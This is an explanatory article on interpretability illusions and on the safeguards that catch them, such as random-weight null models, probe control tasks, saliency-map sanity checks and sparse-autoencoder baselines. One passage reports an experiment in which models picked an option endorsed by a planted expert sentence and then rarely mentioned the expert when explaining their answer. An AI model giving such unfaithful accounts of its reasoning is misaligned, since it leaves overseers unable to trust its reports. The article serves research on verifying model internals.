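# Methodological safeguards against interpretability illusions

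## What is an interpretability illusion, and what does a safeguard check?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Engineers design a network's training procedure, but the training sets its internal numbers, often billions of them, and nobody decides what any one of them is for. Researchers record what a trained network does internally, propose an explanation and test it. Some explanations that looked convincing later turned out to be false. Researchers call these interpretability illusions, and since the late 2010s they have proposed a range of checks for catching them.

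The checks matter because people want to rely on the explanations. A developer might use an internal signal to tell whether a model is lying, or argue that a model is safe because it lacks some dangerous mechanism. In either case, a false explanation could do more harm than no explanation.

### The parts and the tools

Most of this work concerns language models, networks that predict the next piece of a text (a token, roughly a word) from everything before it. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds its own contribution. Activations are the numbers the network computes at some internal point for a given input. In the transformer, the design current chatbots use, each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. For example, a head might carry information from the word "yesterday"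 to a verb five words later. The layer also contains a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each token's list separately. A neuron is a single entry in one of the lists. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use "component" mainly for neurons and heads, which are built into the network.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a shift towards features, which are usually directions in activation space, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. A popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. To work out what a feature stands for, a person or another language model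 reads the texts that activate it most and writes a short feature label, such as "verbs in the past tense".

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence, from a model's activations. Probes only observe the model, whereas ablation and activation patching change its activations. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, its average, or its value on some other input. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) give the example of taking activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" and inserting them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the copied activation carries something that separates the two prompts.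 The experiment doesn't reveal what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Researchers use these interventions to try to identify circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that they claim carry out a particular behaviour.

### Four claims about one neuron

The following example and its numbers are invented. A researcher suspects that neuron N, in the middle of a language model, detects past tense. That claim could mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

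The weakest claim is that tense is readable from N. She collects 2,000 sentences, half of them in the past tense, trains a probe on N's activation alone, and finds that it classifies 94% of new sentences correctly. If her past-tense sentences came from history books and her present-tense ones from recipes, however, N may track the difference between history and cooking instead of tense. In that case, the probe would do no better than chance on a cook's diary, and the claim about tense would be false even though every measurement behind it was correct.

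Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, ran a real version of this experiment on whole layers of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested their probes on sentences from a different source than the training set, and the best ones reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 1.0 for tense. The claim that tense is readable from these layers therefore looks safe, but it is modest, because probes already scored above 90% at the embedding layer, the word vectors a model starts from before its attention heads run. A probe can detect that "walked" is a past-tense form whether or not the model uses that information.

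A stronger claim is that N responds to past tense, meaning that past-tense verbs activate it and other things don't. The usual evidence is a list of the texts that activate N most. Our researcher reads the top fifty, finds a past-tense verb in every one, and labels N "past tense". But N might respond to the letters "ed" at the end of a word. It would then be active at "walked" and "the crooked fence" but not at "sang". The label would be wrong, even though a probe could still guess tense from N well above chance, because so many English verbs form the past with "ed".

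*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes how a part of BERT, a language model from 2018, seemed to stand for different concepts when the texts came from different datasets. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one coordinate supported three confident but incompatible descriptions on three collections of text. Human annotators looked for patterns in sets of top-activating sentences, those that produced the highest activations. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 of BERT's own coordinates and 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. The top-activating sentences did have something in common, but this gave no reason to think the coordinate represented anything in particular in the model.

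A neuron that responds only to past tense may still have no effect on the model's output, because later layers may not use it. Showing that the model uses N for a behaviour, such as keeping a story in the past tense, requires an intervention. Our researcher sets N to zero, and the share of verbs that the model puts in the right tense falls from 80% to 60%. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the ratio of ablated to normal performance, which here is 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 0.25. They also advise comparing this score with the score for random components of matched size, and checking what happens to other behaviours. If zeroing other neurons lowers tense accuracy nearly as much, or if the model's spelling and arithmetic also get much worse, she has measured general damage to the model.

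A feature can also pass a causal test even though it plays no causal role in the model. *Parasite Features* (2026) identifies features that pass because intervening on them works through spurious pathways in the network.

Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes, raises a related problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that steering can show that a direction gives control over a concept without showing that the model's own computation runs through that direction. When Klerings and colleagues steered tense in open-ended sentences, they succeeded 94% of the time with Llama and 96% with Qwen. When the model had to copy or convert a given sentence, their best result was 73%, and badly tuned steering changed the topic or produced broken text. They judged success by running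 their own probes on the new sentences, so any flaw in the probes would also affect the causal result.

The strongest claim is that some set of components is the mechanism. Suppose the researcher proposes N plus two attention heads that bring words like "yesterday" to the verb. She replaces every other component's activation with its average, and the model still gets the tense right 72% of the time, nine tenths of its normal score. That is a good result, but a different trio might match it, because networks often have several routes to the same output. The model may not normally rely on the set she found, even though that set is enough to produce the behaviour.

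Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim and warn that a higher one need not imply those below it. For example, steering along a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model does not itself use that direction. Papers also leave it unclear which claim they are making. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with what each method could establish, and roughly half the claims allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study that depended on assigning a causal strength to verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it measures loose wording more than wrong results.

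### Illusions and safeguards

An interpretability illusion is an explanation of a model's internals that looks well supported but does not describe what the model computes. The evidence for it is usually genuine, so a miscalculated accuracy is a mistake rather than an illusion. Whether a finding is an illusion also depends on the claim based on it. For example, it can be true that tense is readable from a neuron, while the claim that the neuron responds to past tense, based on the same data, is an illusion.

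Sharkey and colleagues use "interpretability illusion" for seemingly convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for claims that appear correct but fail essential sanity checks. Taken literally, the second definition would count a true claim as an illusion if it failed a faulty check, and would leave out a false claim that no check had caught. It seems better to define an illusion as a seemingly convincing claim that misdescribes what the model computes, and to treat the checks as evidence of whether it does.

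A safeguard is a check that an interpretability finding could fail if it were an illusion. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and had sometimes made illusory progress as a result. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) repeats the point that a claim has to be falsifiable before anyone can test it. Testing the tense probe on more history books and more recipes is not a safeguard, because the false claim would pass every time. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models train, warns against validating an explanation only on the distribution that produced it. An interpretability score also can't serve as a safeguard if it is just as high on a network with random weights. Because each check guards only against particular illusions, researchers have to ask which ones it could detect.

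### Two ways for a check to fail

A check can accept a false claim, as causal tests do with parasite features, or reject a true one, an error that gets less attention.

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues proposed a technical definition of "illusion" for methods that intervene on directions in activation space, along with a way to find such illusions. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet this definition, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov's team itself considers sound. Geiger had helped develop the main method being criticized, but this doesn't affect the logic of the objection.

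A worked example from Shi and colleagues shows how easily a test can reject a true claim about what a model stores. Suppose a model stores two yes-or-no properties, $f_1$ and $f_2$, in a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each property is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. A linear probe, which can only scale and shift $h$, explains at most half the variance of either property, however rare the properties are. A decoder that reads positive values of $h$ as "$f_1$ is present" and all other values as "absent" errs only when both properties are present. It explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance of $f_1$, which is about 95% when $p$ is 5%. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the linear probe's poor score that the model does not store $f_1$.

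*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports a case in which an instrument for measuring how much of a direction lies within a given set of directions indicated that a signal was absent. At the same spot, the positive control, a signal the instrument should have detected, scored lower than a random direction. The instrument could not have detected anything there, so its result was not evidence that the signal was absent.

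How much a check's verdict tells researchers depends on how often it passes illusions and how often it rejects sound findings. Suppose 40 of 100 findings are illusions. A check that passes 20% of illusions and rejects 10% of sound findings will pass 8 illusions and 54 sound findings, so the share of illusions drops from 40% to 13%. If the check instead passed 80% of illusions, 32 would pass along with the 54 sound findings, and the share would be 37%, barely below the original 40%. In general, passing a check multiplies the odds that a finding is sound by the pass rate for sound findings divided by the pass rate for illusions. That factor is 4.5 for the first check and about 1.1 for the second.

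Failing a check is weak evidence of an illusion if the check also rejects many sound findings. Among 40 illusions and 60 sound findings, a check that catches 80% of the illusions but rejects half of the sound findings will reject 32 illusions and 30 sound findings, so a rejected finding is about as likely to be sound as not. Measuring either rate requires networks where researchers already know whether the claimed mechanism is present, because the network certainly lacks it or because they built it in.

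The checks below are the main ones for each kind of claim, with the past-tense neuron as the example.

| Claim | How it can be false on real evidence | Checks that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Tense is readable from N | The probe picks up genre or topic | The same probe with shuffled labels or on a random-weight network; sentences from other sources; a non-linear probe before anyone declares the property absent |
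| N responds to past tense | N follows spelling, or the label fits only one collection of texts | New collections of texts; counterexamples such as "sang" and "crooked"; the same labelling procedure on random directions |
| The model uses N to keep a story in the past tense | The intervention does general damage, or works through a path the model does not normally use | Ablation and patching, compared with random components of matched size; effects on unrelated behaviours; tests of the route |
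| N and two heads are the mechanism | Another set does as well, or the model has a backup route | Faithfulness, completeness and minimality; causal scrubbing, which tests a whole hypothesis at once; a search for rival circuits; repeats with other training runs and methods |

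## Would the method give the same result for a random model or shuffled labels?

The best-known case of a standard method detecting an effect that wasn't there comes from brain imaging. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They divided the scan into small cubes called voxels and tested each one for a change in signal while a photograph was on the screen. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed a threshold that a voxel with no response should pass one time in a thousand. Several of the 16 formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

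At that threshold, 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives by chance. Neighbouring voxels are correlated, and the usual processing smooths the image, so false positives tend to cluster and can look like an active brain region. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much looser threshold. Every major software package already offered such corrections. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 brain-imaging studies in *NeuroImage* in 2008 used them, as did 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session.

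Because the salmon was dead, nobody needed a theory of fish cognition to know that the finding was false. A null model is likewise a comparison system that certainly lacks the mechanism in question. For a neural network, the simplest null model is the same architecture with random, untrained weights.

### Comparing with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The researchers fed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for a link to whether the review was positive or negative. At various layers, principal components (the main directions in which the activations vary) correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests resolves this case, as it did for the fish.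 Cases are harder when a result is far above chance but a random network does just as well.

To catch these, the researchers propose a test for any method that yields a score, such as a probe's accuracy. Run the method on the trained network and record the score. Then give the network fresh random weights, run the whole method again, and repeat until there are B random networks with a score each. The p-value is

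$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks scoring at least as high as the trained one}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are just enough to get below 0.05. Any search must be repeated on each random network. A researcher who tries twelve layers and reports the best one must also take the best of twelve from each random network. Otherwise she fails to correct for multiple comparisons, as in the salmon study's uncorrected analysis.

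The researchers compared three probing results with results from 100 random networks each. For sentiment, tested on 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but no layer beat the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat them. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. For this task, the random networks kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, which still supports the claim that the model represents geography, though much of the evidence for it was already in the word embeddings.

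*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for readable features in the raw activation coordinates of three open models. When the researchers repeated the search with random weights, none of 175 features reached the cutoff in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in Mistral 7B. The average score for Qwen fell from 0.80 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. But they used a single random seed, and with one random network per model the smallest p-value the formula above can give is 0.5, so their case rests on the size of the gap between the trained and random models.

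### Saliency maps: an early use of the test, and the objections

Researchers studying image classifiers were the first to address this question. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that a classifier's decision supposedly depends on. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that some of these maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier at all. A map that shows the outline of a bird can therefore easily lead a viewer to believe that the classifier detected the bird.

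"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The weight-randomization test re-initializes a trained classifier's layers one by one from the top down, recomputing the saliency map each time, until every layer is random. If the map stays the same, it can't show what the classifier learned. The label-randomization test compares the trained classifier's map with that of a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. This second network memorizes its training set to above 95% accuracy but does no better than guessing on new images. If the two maps look the same, they can't explain the relation between images and labels.

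Two simple methods passed: plain gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the output, and GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed the weight test, as did its combination with GradCAM, because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether one compared signed or absolute values. The bird's outline remained visible after the team had randomized many layers, but the signs of the map's values stopped matching the original's almost at once. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the input, so the input's shape shows through even when the gradient is noise.

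Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had confounded the result. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a good map of a trained network highlights it and a map of a random network may well do the same. In that case, the similarity is not evidence about the method. They built tasks in which the right answer should differ from what a random network responds to. In one, they joined two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name the object from one group and ignore the other. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained ones, so it passed. Their experiments tested only random weights, not shuffled labels.

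Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further problems. First, the test favors maps that change a lot, which favors noise. They proved that, under mild conditions, a pure-noise map gets the best expected similarity score. Second, randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's activity unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. They then ran an occlusion test, which covers parts of the image with a blurred copy and checks whether the prediction changes as the map implies. Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient on this test, the reverse of their ranking under randomization.

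Neither paper disputes that a map should depend on the model it is meant to explain. But their objections make the test a poor way to rank methods, since a useless noisy map passes and a decent map can fail for reasons unrelated to the method. The argument about unchanged lower layers is much weaker once every layer is random, and Guided Backprop's maps on ordinary photographs persisted even then. It still seems fair to conclude from the original result that, on ordinary images, a Guided Backprop map is weak evidence about what the classifier learned.

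### Control tasks and selectivity

Random networks show how much training contributed to a probe's score, but not how much the probe itself contributed. A probe is also a trained classifier, and a powerful one can learn a task that the activations merely make possible. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for this.

They began with part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the real ones, and kept it fixed. "Pizza" might get the tag for past-tense verbs, and would then have it in every sentence. Since grammar has nothing to do with these tags, a probe can only succeed by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

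$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it learned the random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely changed accuracy on the real tags (97.2%) and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the usual remedy for overpowered probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

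Hewitt and Liang also applied their linear probe to an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. The control-task column below can be calculated from the other two.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 2 has probably learned something about parts of speech, even though its accuracy is only 0.3 points higher than an untrained network's. Word identity is harder to recover from layer 2, so a probe that still gets 96.6% there must be relying less on memorized words and more on something the network learned. Hewitt and Liang also describe an earlier study by Zhang and Bowman, in which trained and untrained networks scored almost the same until the experimenters cut the probe's training data, and then the trained ones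 scored significantly better. The sentiment result for BERT may have a similar explanation, since single words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment of many film reviews, and a probe with enough examples can learn them from a random network.

Low selectivity can mean that the probe is too powerful, or that word identity is easy to read from the activations being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that replaces the separate classifier with a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The researchers attribute this to the assumption that a control score reflects only the probe. To learn random tags, a probe must identify the word, and it gets that information from the activations.

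Random labels also need to fit the shortcut a researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To check for this, the researchers ran one control that gave all activations at a given position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. A second control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so position could not help a probe tell those activations apart. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

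### Shuffled labels for an intervention

An intervention can mislead in the same way as a probe, because pushing activations in almost any direction changes the output somewhat. The usual control is to push them the same distance in a random direction. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that this may not be enough.

He tested whether a model's explanation of its answer uses the information that caused the answer. He gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which a domain expert endorsed a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When he asked the models why they had chosen it, they rarely mentioned the expert. Their explanations might still depend on the endorsement, so he looked for a direction in the activations that encoded the endorsed option, erased it, and measured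 whether the start of the explanation changed.

In Llama-3.2-3B he found a direction that looked convincing. His fit explained about 95% of the variance in held-out activation differences. Erasing the direction moved the explanation's next-word probabilities only 0.28% as much as actually changing the expert's verdict did. This effect was tiny, but its confidence interval excluded zero, and in all three seeds it was larger than that of a random direction drawn to match the spread of the activations.

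Then he ran the same fitting procedure on scrambled labels, so the direction it produced no longer corresponded to the option the expert had named. Erasing this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. He had decided in advance that the upper end of the confidence interval for the control's share had to be below 50%, so the finding failed. Taking 70% as typical, less than 0.1% of the full shift could be specific to the expert's choice.

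The scrambled control is stricter than the random one because it is fit to the same activation differences as the real direction, namely what changes inside the model when the expert names another option. It therefore points to places that are sensitive to the expert's sentence in general and loses only the link to a specific option. A random direction matched to the overall spread of the activations mostly reflects differences between questions, which account for most of that spread, and has no particular connection to the sentence. If the explanation shifts whenever something disturbs the sentence-sensitive places, erasing the scrambled direction will shift it too, while erasing the random one may not. The size of the edit doesn't account for the result, since erasing the random direction changed the activations about 1.9 times as much as erasing the real one, and erasing the scrambled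 direction changed them by about the same amount as the real one.

A control this similar to the real method can also reject valid results. There were at most seven options and the fit was very good, so scrambled labels should yield some mixture of the same few option directions. Erasing that mixture probably removes some real information about the expert's choice, which would inflate the control's share. Eftekharizadeh notes a different mismatch, that scrambling changes which pairs of options the fit compares, and concludes only that the data do not establish the causal claim.

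He applied the same rules to three other models. Qwen3-1.7B showed no effect to explain, and Qwen3-8B showed an effect of about a hundredth of a percent, which failed the control. Llama-3.2-1B passed, in an experiment that swapped the information instead of erasing it. But the edit to the real direction was about three times as large as the edit to the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the edit to the random one, so the pass may only reflect the larger edit. Checking the size of the edits takes little work, and in this study it made the one positive result less convincing.

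### Which null model?

A network with random weights can be a much harder baseline to beat than chance. It receives the same words as the trained network, and its layers mix the word vectors without destroying them, so a probe can often recover which words were present. The architecture also contributes something, as in work cited by Adebayo and colleagues where image networks that start from random weights learn to remove noise and fill in missing regions using only a single image. In a comparison of language models with brain recordings, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) describes random-weight models as a matched reference for measuring whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitting step. A shuffled-label test instead measures whether the method could have got its score by luck.

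*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models besides full randomization and recommends that researchers say which one they used. The table shows the main ones, along with control tasks.

| Null model | What it preserves | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Training produced the finding |
| Trained embeddings, random layers above | The word vectors as well | The layers above add to the word vectors |
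| One block re-initialized | Everything learned elsewhere | The finding depends on that block |
| Activations rotated at random | All the information, but in different coordinates | The particular neurons matter |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the model learned early | The finding emerged later in training |
| Labels shuffled example by example | Activations and fitting method | The score is not luck |
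| Control task, one random label per word | Activations, fitting method and word identity | The probe uses more than memorized words |

Random rotation is a natural control for the past-tense neuron in the earlier example, because the claim is about one neuron. It would be useless for testing a claim that tense is readable somewhere in the layer, since a linear probe does equally well before and after a rotation.

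The choice of null model can decide the result. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, used an AI system to propose and test 141 hypotheses about models trained on gene activity. About 27 were positive against their primary null model, but fewer than 15 beat every null model. One hypothesis was that genes form loops in the model's internal space. The loops were significant against shuffled activations in at least 11 of 12 layers in all three tissue datasets. They were significant in 0 of 24 tests against a null that rewired the links between neighbouring genes while keeping each gene's number of neighbours. Kendiukhov takes this to mean that the loops come from the specific pattern of neighbours. But the rewired graphs lack that pattern and produced comparable loops, which suggests that the loops reflect little more than how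 many neighbours each gene has.

A badly matched null can also make a sound result look worse than random. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often a claim about a circuit changes when researchers make different but equally defensible analysis choices. With all circuit sizes pooled, claims changed for 73% of pairs of analyses for real circuits and 68% for random ones. The real circuits seemed less stable because a random circuit with more than 1,000 connections touches every component in the model, so it always leads to the same claim. When the researchers compared circuits of equal size, claims changed for 27% of pairs for real circuits and 42% for random ones.

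Researchers can also use null models to measure how many illusions a check lets through. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) does this for a common check on proposed mappings between the internal representations of two networks. The check accepts a mapping if either its reconstruction accuracy or a general similarity score is high, but the similarity score doesn't depend on the mapping, so it stays the same when a random rotation scrambles the mapping. The check accepted 12 of 20 null mappings between language models and 12 of 15 between protein models. Even if it accepts every genuine mapping, passing it multiplies the odds that a mapping is genuine by only about 1.7 for the language models and 1.25 for the protein models. Testing whether a change in one network carried over to the other as the mapping predicted rejected all of the nulls.

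The same paper shows that a perfect score against null models can mean little. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two small language models and labelled each feature with the next word it was most associated with. Their test for a strong association rejected all 16 artificial features. They then removed each of 405 accepted features from the model and checked whether this hurt predictions of its word more than predictions of other words. It did for 45% of them, against 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The labels therefore carried real information, but the ablation did not support the label for more than half of the accepted features.

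## Do learned feature dictionaries beat random ones and simpler methods?

Features can beat a null model and still fail an ablation because nothing in a sparse autoencoder's training requires them to matter to the model. The autoencoder sees only activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ by adding up the features' directions $d_j$, each weighted by its activation:

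$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term of the loss penalizes bad reconstruction, the second penalizes having many active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A model may store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which may work because only a few concepts are present at a time. If so, a large dictionary that uses few entries at once might recover them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained dictionaries on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK, for example, keeps the $k$ largest feature activations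 and sets the rest to zero.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers rely on substitute scores. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces. The auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from its label. Sparse probing finds the one or few features that best separate two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and tests how accurately a classifier can use them to sort new examples. Causal editing might replace some of the feature activations on "Paris" with those on "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

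### Dictionaries trained on random networks

As a null model, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features were active on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. From reading the features, they concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the text alone supplies. According to Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, auto-interpretability scores in Bricken and colleagues' study also separated the trained network from the random one.

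Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a copy with every weight matrix, including the word embeddings, redrawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained one;
- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings;
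- the model's actual starting weights, before any training;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time.

The noise version was a negative control. Its activations had no consistent link to particular words, so labels should not have predicted them. The team drew 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama-3.1-70B write the labels and make the predictions. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the noise version scored close to chance, while the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. Their reconstruction measures were also much closer to each other than to the control's. Randomized versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, which fits the earlier result on a one-layer transformer.

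The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A feature that is active only on "span" is easy to label, and the label predicts its activity almost perfectly. The human readers in the first study could discount such features as uninteresting, but they receive top auto-interpretability scores.

A random network can produce features like this because it preserves the sparse structure of its input. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active items and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same active items in new directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that a small random network makes its inputs sparser. They leave open how much each effect contributes to the results on language models.

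One simple measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, the team calculated what share $p_t$ of its total activation fell on each token $t$ in its top-activating texts, and took the entropy of those shares:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that is active only on "span" has an entropy of zero, and one that is equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the randomized models, it tended to stay low. But the noise control had high entropy throughout, because its features were active on words roughly at random. High entropy is therefore evidence that a feature is abstract only if the label also predicts the feature's activity.

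The overlap in scores extends beyond Pythia. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on a random GPT-2 can also get high label scores, although their features do not recur when the autoencoders are retrained with another seed. The result may depend on a large dictionary, however. *The Signs Were Always There*, which worked with raw activation coordinates, also ran an unsupervised search on its random networks. The search yielded 0 features out of 200 for two models and 1 out of 200 for the third, and that one was active on unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed".

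This doesn't mean that every feature of a trained model is an artifact. The strongest evidence in *Towards Monosemanticity* is the effect of features on the model's output, which the autoencoder never sees in training. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. When the researchers set it to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. Correlations in the text could explain when the feature is active, but not why the model then uses it to predict Arabic tokens. The researchers chose this feature partly because it was easy to analyze, so the result shows that such features exist but is weak evidence about the typical feature.

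### Random dictionaries for a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the design. They kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the dictionary. If the scores detect real features, they reasoned, a fully trained dictionary should easily beat one whose key parts never learned anything. They used three baselines:

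1. The frozen decoder gives each feature a random direction and never changes it. The encoder trains as usual.
2. The soft-frozen decoder also starts from random directions, but lets each one move as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
3. The frozen encoder fixes the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

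They trained all the dictionaries on the same 500 million tokens. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, with 73,728 features per dictionary. The abstract compares trained and frozen dictionaries at 0.90 against 0.87 for auto-interpretability, 0.72 against 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.72 against 0.73 for causal editing. These pairs take the best baseline for each score. The full results for one popular design, BatchTopK, with about 160 features active per token, are less even:

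| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained dictionary on everything. Across three model layers, two designs and five frozen variants, the trained dictionary was significantly ahead in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in sparse probing and 20 of 30 in causal editing. Each average came from only three seeds, so the remaining gaps may be real but too small to detect, and it is too strong to say that the frozen variants match the trained dictionary. Even so, in sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.50, the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained dictionary's gain over guessing with directions that never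 changed. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with almost any concept by luck. This is the same multiple comparisons problem as in the salmon study.

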